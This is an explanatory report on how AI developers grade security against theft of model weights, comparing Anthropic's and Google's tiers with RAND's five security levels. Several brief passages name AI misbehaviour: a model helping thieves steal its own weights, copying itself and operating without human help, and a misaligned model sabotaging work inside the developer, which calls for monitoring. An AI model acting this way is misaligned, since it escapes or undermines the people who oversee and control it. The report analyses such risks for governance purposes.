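# AI developers' security tiers and how they compare with the RAND levels

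## What is a security tier, and what are the RAND levels?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, on how they will handle a model that could cause severe harm. A safety framework links what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Some safeguards concern people who use the model through the developer's own service. Others protect the model from theft, and these are usually graded so that more dangerous models must be harder to steal. A security tier is one of these grades.

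Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others have each drawn up their own security tiers, with different names and different attackers in mind. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, provides a common measure in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attack that a system can probably withstand.

### Why stolen weights matter

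Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to rebuild such a model needs all of those training inputs, but a thief who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure into which the numbers fit, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

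Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. Unlike ordinary misuse, it removes most of the model's safeguards. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can filter their requests, keep logs and close accounts, but it can do none of this to someone running a stolen copy. The copy does keep its training to refuse harmful requests, though this is weak protection. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) judged that a thief could almost certainly undo such training through fine-tuning (a further, much shorter round of training) for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic therefore chose to classify a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the finished product has been trained to withhold them.

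The developer also cannot take the copy back, and it cannot patch or switch off a model that runs on someone else's machines. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The RAND levels do not apply to models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, because guarding a particular copy achieves nothing once anyone can download the model.

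AI developers have several secrets worth stealing, and model weights are among the easier ones to guard. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a transfer that large is easier to notice, and most staff who use the model never need to read the full file.

Theft also matters once a developer has finished training a dangerous model, even if it has not sold access to anyone. Anthropic separated "deployment risks", which come from active use of a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one.

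### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, an AI developer promises to apply a stated security tier to any model that reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer defines the threshold in advance and tests its models for that ability.

A model can cross a threshold between two tests during training, so the timing of the tests matters. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed to make the tests trigger before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered and the required security was not ready.

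This design requires expensive security only for the models that need it, but it relies on the tests being accurate. Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will also underprotect it, however strong the tier's written requirements are.

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. The policy drew on a scheme that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, were developing. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government encouraged other developers to publish their policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December,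 and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government published these on 21 May 2024 in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and more companies had joined by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of the three earliest frameworks, reproduces the main pledges. Each company pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how it would stay within them, including by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, all sixteen said they would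 publish frameworks before the following summit, in France.

These pledges were voluntary, and the one on weights did not specify what attacker "robust" referred to or how to measure it, so each company had to decide what the word meant. The companies also revise these decisions, so any claim about a developer's tier needs a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, had reached version 3.1 by April of that year.

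### The five RAND levels

RAND wanted outsiders to be able to judge how secure a company's security measures actually make it. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security. They listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attack.

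RAND calls these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and each security level is meant to protect against the class with the same number. The original definitions give rough upper limits for the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, repeats these definitions unchanged and extends the scale from weights to the research ideas behind them.

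| Level | Attack class | Rough size of the operation | Example attacker | Aim of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | Probably stop amateur attempts |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | Probably stop most untargeted or moderate-effort professional attacks |
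| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal hacker group; disgruntled employee | Probably stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored hacker group; foreign intelligence agency | Probably stop most standard operations by such institutions |
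| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure developed over decades | One of the most capable states, pursuing a top priority | Support a plausible claim to stop most such operations |

The scale classifies operations, so one attacker can appear at more than one level. A skilled hacker group that attacks at random belongs in OC2, but the same group may reach OC3 when it picks a target and prepares. An intelligence service may run OC4 operations routinely and reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities. "Secure against states" could therefore refer to more than one level, and a developer that uses the phrase has to say which kind of state operation it means.

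The budget limit also rises unevenly, growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The highest figures make defenders look safer than they are, because a state has already paid for much of what it uses. RAND points out that such an attacker can reuse its tools, so one more operation costs it far less than building the capability from nothing.

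SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds both insiders and organised crime, because RAND judged that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, so a company could defend well against outside criminals and badly against its own staff, or the reverse. It would not have reached SL3 in either case.

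None of the levels guarantees security. SL1 to SL4 are defined by what a system can "likely" thwart, and SL5 requires only that the claim be plausible. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and expected that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

### Goals and benchmarks

Each level has a goal and a benchmark, and much of the confusion about "meeting" a RAND level comes from mixing them up. The goal is the outcome in the table above, such as probably stopping crime syndicates or insiders. The benchmark is a list of example measures that RAND estimates are the minimum for a system that achieves the goal. The SL3 list includes approval by more than one person for sensitive access to the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and two independent layers of security. The SL4 list increases the number of layers to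 four, and the SL5 list to eight. Each list also includes all the measures from lower levels.

RAND assigned security measures to levels by asking which attacks each class of attacker could carry out. If an attack first becomes feasible at OC3, the defence against it belongs in SL3. RAND then adjusted the result using expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL2 benchmark is therefore more reliable to cite than the SL4 benchmark.

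RAND wrote that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. A company might reach the goal by somewhat different means, or it might carry out nearly every measure and still lose the weights, for instance because a less secure copy sits elsewhere on its network.

Developers refer to RAND in different ways, which affects how easily others can hold them to their word. A promise to meet the goal of a level commits a developer to fewer checkable steps than a promise to carry out its benchmark. An auditor can check whether two people must approve a copy of the weights. But whether a system would "likely" defeat ten professionals over several months is a matter of judgement, and RAND calls such assessments challenging and even controversial.

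### What to look for in a tier

How much protection a tier offers depends on its attacker scope, controls, capability threshold and any exception clause. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes all four in the tier it recommends for models able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The attacker scope covers the kinds of attacker the developer says it will stop and those it leaves out. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for these models. This tier starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, but its description doesn't mention states. Google reasons that the people such a model would help most, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to mount an OC3-level theft. That argument holds if the person who steals the weights is also the one who makes the weapon, but it is weaker if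 a more capable group steals the weights and then sells or publishes them.

Controls are the concrete measures, such as background checks or round-the-clock incident response. Google lists both among the measures that Security Level 2+ "may include", so it indicates the kind of protection it has in mind without committing to any single measure.

A security tier begins to apply when a model reaches its capability threshold. Google sets this threshold at the point where a model gives low- to medium-resourced actors enough help, in its reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A modest tier with a low threshold may be in force years before a demanding tier with a high threshold protects any model. Two developers can also name the same RAND level but apply it to models with very different capabilities.

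An exception clause in Google's framework lets the company comply without meeting the recommended security tier, even for a model that has crossed the threshold. Google accepts a model for further development or deployment if the model's security reaches the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One ground it gives is that the security matches that of other models with similar capability. Another is that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

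## How did Anthropic define its security standards from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic published three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 2023 and early 2025. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, version 2.0 on 15 October 2024 and version 2.1 on 31 March 2025. All three grade safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level has a security part, which protects the model's weights, and a deployment part, which limits what people can do with the model.

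In version 1.0, an ASL could refer to a set of safeguards or to a model, so Anthropic referred to "ASL-3 models". From version 2.0 onwards, the term refers only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. A model can therefore need stronger security without needing stronger deployment measures. Over the three versions, Anthropic barely changed the security text of ASL-2, rewrote that of ASL-3 and left ASL-4 as an outline.

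### ASL-2, the starting level

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model in 2023, under ASL-2, and all its models were still at that level in March 2025. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that merely possessing such a model did not create a significant risk of catastrophe. But it still treated the weights as core intellectual property to be protected from hackers and insiders.

In version 1.0 of the ASL-2 standard, Anthropic promised to defend weights and code "against opportunistic attackers". In version 2.0, it required a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Neither version defines "opportunistic", which usually describes attackers who take whatever is easy to reach.

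Most of the controls are good practice for any technology company. Anthropic reviews its suppliers, logs visitors, trains staff and ties each employee's access to their job. It divides its network so that a single break-in exposes only part of it, and strictly limits where copies of the weights may be stored. Outside checks include SOC 2, a common audit of a company's security controls.

Version 2.0 removed one ASL-2 commitment, to watch for distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic explained that ASL-2 models had not yet reached harmful capability thresholds, though it still considered distillation a concern for more capable models.

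### ASL-3 in version 1.0

In 2023, a model needed ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could do using search engines and textbooks, or if it showed an early ability to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic measured this ability with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and a model that passed half of them met the threshold.

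Anthropic committed to security strong enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights". It added that advanced attackers, such as states, should be unable to steal them "without significant expense". An appendix described this second requirement more loosely, as "some defense against state-level attackers".

In a footnote, Anthropic counted hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers, whether they were persistent or opportunistic. It excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, and said it would consider those groups, and states themselves, at higher levels.

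In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that under ASL-3 no state operation, even one aimed specifically at the company, could steal from it without significant expense, but it never said how much expense would be significant. RAND puts the budget of a standard operation by a leading cyber institution at up to $10 million. Readers could not tell whether a theft at that cost would mean that ASL-3 had failed or had worked as intended.

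If a model turned out to have passed the threshold during training, before these measures were ready, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights. The chief executive and the head of information security would then meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights.

### Which attackers version 2.0 covers

Version 2.0 replaced the broad categories with lists of groups. The ASL-3 Security Standard now required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs that hack for profit, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own staff, along with state programmes that used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques (i.e., not novel attack chains)". An attack chain is the series of steps an intruder takes from a first foothold to the target.

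Anthropic placed two kinds of attacker out of scope:

- state-backed programmes that single out Anthropic, for example by using new attack chains or compromising an insider
- around ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attack chains from zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about

These lists are much clearer than the 2023 wording, but Anthropic also withdrew part of its earlier promise. Under version 1.0, a state that specifically targeted Anthropic for theft was supposed to face significant expense. The ASL-3 standard in version 2.0 includes no commitment to protect against such a state. The changelog understates this change by saying that it "clarified which actors are in and out of scope".

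The lists also leave unclear whether an attack is in scope when a state intelligence service singles out Anthropic but uses only well-known methods, such as forged emails to its engineers. The attack is targeted, which puts it out of scope, but it involves no novel attack chain, which suggests that it is in scope. Much real espionage could fit this description.

Version 1.0 included controls against insiders but did not specify which insiders they should stop. Version 2.0 added most insiders to the attacker scope but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. In May 2025, version 2.2 widened this exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general.

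Anthropic said it left out targeted state operations because it expected further testing to confirm that a model under ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. For weapons, the idea is that an advanced state programme already has the expertise the model would offer a beginner. But when Anthropic published version 2.0, it had not yet written the thresholds for this testing. The exclusion took effect in October 2024, and the first threshold on help to state weapons programmes followed in March 2025.

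The argument is also weaker for a model that speeds up AI research, because a well-resourced state might gain more from it than a criminal group. Anthropic recognised this in version 2.0, where it set ASL-3 security as the minimum for such a model and expected to need a higher standard to protect against theft by states.

### From listed measures to intended results

In version 1.0, ASL-3 security was largely a list of actions, which Anthropic called "security themes" and committed to taking. Version 2.0 sets out broad areas that the company must address and gives examples of what it expects to include. On the day it released version 2.0, Anthropic also published a separate list of planned controls, which it described as non-binding.

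| Subject | Version 1.0 (commitment) | Version 2.0 (requirement or expectation) | October 2024 plan (non-binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Through managed interfaces, with no direct downloads | Keep access to a minimum and monitor it | Temporary access only, with a stated reason, a hardware key and employee approval |
| Insider threats | Controls that need more than one person | "Robust insider risk controls" | Approval by several parties, several clearance levels and a structured insider threat programme |
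| Software on staff devices | Only allowed software can run | Only approved programs run | Only approved programs run, on every device |
| Queries to the model | A limit for each set of credentials | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Decoys | Effective honeypots | Techniques to deceive intruders | Honeypots, including fake model weights |
| Premises | Sweeps for intrusions | Physical security | Sweeps for intruders and surveillance devices, plus staged break-ins |
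| Attack testing | A dedicated in-house red team with access to design and code | Independent testing by well-known experts | Outside red teams and an in-house security team |

A honeypot is a fake system or file that sets off an alarm when an intruder accesses it, and a red team is a group that attacks its client or employer to find weaknesses.

Most of the ideas from 2023 survived in some form, and the 2024 plan describes several of them in more detail than version 1.0 did. But Anthropic became less firmly bound to them. The company could drop fake weights or hardware keys from its plans without breaking version 2.0, as long as it still judged itself highly protected. The limit on queries disappeared.

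Anthropic based the lists in version 1.0 on a preview of RAND's work and said that, after RAND's report came out, it would publish "a more comprehensive list" of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures it had put in place. RAND published the report in May 2024. When Anthropic released version 2.0 that October, critics pointed out that the promised ASL-3 list had never appeared, and the new policy no longer mentioned it.

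Anthropic originally promised to list the security measures it had implemented. The non-binding plan partly serves that purpose. It covers 17 areas, from software inventories to physical searches, but Anthropic wrote only that "many" of the measures were already in place, without saying which.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the standard

*Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) shows that Anthropic was already revising the policy in May of that year. In the changelog to version 2.0, Anthropic said it had made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved.

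Anthropic reported four cases from its first year under the policy in which it had not met the exact terms of version 1.0. It finished one round of tests three days late, and it replaced some of the listed autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

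All four cases concern tests of what models can do. None involves a security control that proved useless or impossible to carry out, so they are weak evidence for loosening the security text in particular.

There is still a good argument for requiring results instead of specific measures. A fixed list can keep a security team busy with work that no longer addresses the main danger, and RAND did not want companies to treat even its own benchmarks as a complete standard. The new text is also more specific about which attackers Anthropic must stop, which matters more than the exact choice of software.

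Critics objected that the text had become too vague to hold the company to. Deciding what counts as "highly protected" takes judgement, as does deciding whether a developer has met the goals of the RAND levels. Another developer that adopted version 2.0 word for word would have little idea what to build. The supporters' argument is persuasive only if someone independent checks the judgement, and even some critics accepted a results-based standard on that condition.

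In the new standard, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work. It had put its own share at around 8% in May 2024, so it could meet this expectation without increasing that share.

### How Anthropic would show that it meets ASL-3

Version 1.0 did not specify what evidence would prove that ASL-3 security was in place. A Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, reported on progress each quarter. The reports went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

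Version 2.0 is stronger here. To claim that it meets the standard, Anthropic must satisfy four criteria:

1. It must model the threats, which means working out who might attack, what they would go after and how. The policy suggests MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, as a guide.
2. It must follow recognised security frameworks and extend them where needed. This covers access controls, the safety of hardware and software supplies, monitoring and staffing.
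3. It must develop plans to audit the security programme and report the findings to management.
4. It must document how models will meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's systems, such as those of a cloud provider.

The third criterion requires Anthropic to "develop plans" for audits, which the company "expects" to include independent checks of its threat model, tests on a sample of controls, and attacks by outside experts. The criterion does not require an auditor to conclude that Anthropic is highly protected before the company can claim to meet ASL-3.

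Anthropic gathers the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is convincing and share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. They must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. The policy calls for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Anthropic publishes summaries, and it notifies the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection.

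The people who judge the security therefore also run the company that wants to release the model. Version 2.0 makes their reasoning easier to examine inside Anthropic, where some staff can read a lightly redacted report and flag breaches anonymously. Outsiders have far less information for checking the conclusion.

If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If ASL-3 security is not ready at that point, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve temporary measures that give the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network that meets the standard. If temporary measures are not enough, Anthropic must delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the required security is in place.

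Both versions contain an exception clause. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The condition in version 2.0 is easier to meet. Anthropic might reduce its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

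### What Anthropic said about RAND's levels

Anthropic drew on RAND's work from the beginning. It developed the ASL-3 measures of version 1.0 in consultation with Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, and others it did not name who wrote RAND's report, which was still unpublished. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 list *Securing AI Model Weights* among the publications that Anthropic would align with "where appropriate", alongside advice from government security agencies and general security standards.

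Anthropic did not state in any of the three versions which RAND level ASL-3 corresponds to. It took its numbering from biosafety levels and published it eight months before RAND's report, so the similar names ASL-3 and SL3 are not evidence of a link. The phrase "can likely thwart" in version 2.0's description of ASL-2 resembles RAND's definitions, but Anthropic named no RAND level there either. Outsiders have to match the two scales by comparing attackers and controls.

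### What Anthropic said about ASL-4 security

Anthropic's fullest account of ASL-4 security is its earliest, in version 1.0. It offered "a possible sketch" in which theft would be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if the thieves had help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. This would require stronger security than the best-protected technology companies have, and perhaps rooms and software built to the standards that American intelligence agencies use for top-secret material. Outside auditors would check the measures. Anthropic expected the work to require new research and several years of planning.

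Anthropic called all this a guess and did not develop it in the next versions. Version 2.0 does not describe ASL-4 security, and Anthropic said only that it was still working out which capabilities would require that level.

Version 2.1 filled in the capabilities. Anthropic named two thresholds that lead to ASL-4:

- **CBRN-4** concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. For biology, Anthropic's working definition was a team with the skills of new PhD graduates that, with the model's help, could come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic "expected" this threshold to require ASL-4 security.
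- **AI R&D-5** concerns AI research. A model reaches it when it causes a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. ASL-4 security is the minimum here, and Anthropic thought that an even higher standard might be necessary.

Anthropic set the second threshold at a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute within one year. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better training methods contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year, and that improvements made after the main training run contributed another factor of 3. Together these multiply effective compute by about 35 a year. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

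In version 2.0, a single AI research threshold covered both this dramatic acceleration and a more modest ability, fully automating the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic expected to need protection against states in either case, though especially for the acceleration. Version 2.1 made the modest ability a separate threshold, AI R&D-4. This threshold required a written argument that the model's own goals do not create unacceptable risks, but only ASL-3 security, which included no promise to protect the model's weights from a targeted state operation.

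Version 2.1 describes the ASL-4 standard only in a parenthetical remark, which says that it "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". The remark does not distinguish an intelligence service's routine operations from its top priorities, although RAND's cost figures for the two differ a hundredfold. It also omits the 2023 point about thieves with help from employees, and it does not list any controls or say what evidence Anthropic would have to produce. For CBRN-4, the company said it planned to add details "in a future update".

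Whether this broke an earlier promise depends on which passage of version 1.0 one reads. In one, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and a footnote defined an ASL as primarily a set of safety measures, so Anthropic owed a description of the ASL-4 safeguards. Elsewhere, it promised only to define the ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them. CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 meet much of that narrower promise.

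Version 2.1 then dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It would still describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

ASL-4 security was still undefined when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Version 2.2 of its policy, issued that same month, left the details to a future update. Anthropic rewrote the entire policy in the next version, 3.0, in February 2026.

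## How does Anthropic's 2026 policy set security requirements?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the earlier text entirely. Earlier versions required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if the required security was not ready. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

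Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused to improve its protection while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to reach the highest security levels alone.

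Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Its security measures are the same as in the February version, but Anthropic has changed two of the capability thresholds that trigger them.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.4 has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plan and its recommendation to every developer of leading models. The table below covers only the parts on security.

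| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | RAND level named |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the present ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates | None |
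| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model can stand in for scarce human experts | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Make catastrophic harm through stolen or altered weights unlikely, even from well-resourced attackers | Roughly SL4, in the recommendation only |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk | Restrict, monitor and review what the model does inside the company; nothing on theft of weights | None |
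| **Automated research:** the model can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams | Complete research projects on extreme security; keep central records of critical AI development and search them for threats | Stop theft from helping any team cause catastrophic harm, including teams backed by leading states; guard against staff with the highest access | Roughly SL4, in the recommendation only |

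Anthropic recommends about RAND's SL4 for models that help create novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research, but it doesn't specify a RAND level for any threshold in its own plan.

The SL4 recommendation is also loosely worded. Anthropic wrote that adequate protection "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, because developers inside one would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. The recommended level could therefore fall if more of the likely attackers joined, or rise if a leading state stayed outside and wanted the weights badly enough.

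Anthropic's stated aim in the entry on automated research goes further than the RAND level, in that theft should give no significant help even to teams backed by "top-tier states". But RAND places top-priority operations by such states in SL5, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for one.

For the first threshold, Anthropic's own plan is stricter than its recommendation to the industry. ASL-3 covers organised criminals and corporate spies, while the recommendation covers only opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends about SL4 to everyone but commits itself only to protection "at least as strong" as ASL-3.

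Anthropic's plan for automated research consists of projects and monitoring, and sets no level of weight protection. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

### What became of the ASL labels and ASL-4

Anthropic kept the ASL labels for its existing protections but stopped using them for future ones. It had found a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should cover.

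ASL-3 is therefore now mainly the name of an existing set of measures. Version 3.0 links to the May 2025 announcement that ASL-3 protections were in force, but it does not reproduce the earlier ASL-3 Security Standard, which listed the attackers in and out of scope and set four criteria for proving compliance. In its report from that month, Anthropic described the security measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. They included limits on how fast data can leave the network, approval by two people, control over the software on staff devices, and set procedures for changing systems.

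Sophisticated insiders were already outside the scope of ASL-3 by then. Anthropic explains in the changelog that it excluded them partly because the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) than from theft. It also thought that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. Anthropic did not take enough account of publication, since a single insider who posted the weights online would give a great many people a model without safeguards.

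Anthropic's ASL-3 promise has also changed. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers and let it choose its controls. In 2026, it promises only to keep its measures at least as robust as they already are. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals that version 3.0 requires, Anthropic (2026) writes that it hopes and expects to remain highly protected but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This caution is reasonable because attackers adapt, but it also means that a successful theft by a criminal group would not by itself show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

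Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the ASL-4 security standard, which version 2.1 had required at the highest thresholds for weapons and AI research. The two SL4 recommendations are its nearest successors, although the new weapons threshold differs from the old one. RAND described SL4 in far more detail than Anthropic ever described ASL-4, so the recommended level is now clearer, but Anthropic no longer promises to reach it.

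In the announcement, Anthropic said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined" until it knew more about the models that would need them. It had considered defining them to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Version 3.0 also has no direct successor to AI R&D-4, the lower threshold for automated research, which had required ASL-3 security. Anthropic wrote only that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

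### When the recommendations could bind Anthropic

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them could make Anthropic delay a model:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
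- **Competitors are well protected.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

The third commitment applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

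"Highly capable" refers only to models that cross the automated research threshold. A model that crossed only the novel weapons threshold would not trigger either delay, so the policy would not require Anthropic to give it SL4 security. Even for automated research, the conditions depend on competitors' plans and security, which companies seldom know. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applied.

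These conditional delays are weaker than the earlier commitment to pause, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He slightly overstates this, since Anthropic must still maintain its ASL-3 protections and report on them, but he is largely right about security beyond ASL-3. As before, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's case. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors already create.

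### How later versions changed the thresholds

Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, clarified the automated research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in cases the policy does not cover. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the novel weapons threshold, and version 3.4 revised the automated research threshold again.

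The rewritten thresholds matter for security because the SL4 recommendations apply only above them. In February, the novel weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's current wording requires more capability, because the model must be able to replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to such weapons. With the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates would have to be able to do everything from design to release without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. However, the current wording requires less harm, which need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

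According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August that its models might give significant help to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. By that assessment, the SL4 recommendation for weapons does not yet apply. It is unclear whether the recommendation would have applied under the February wording, which also required far greater destruction.

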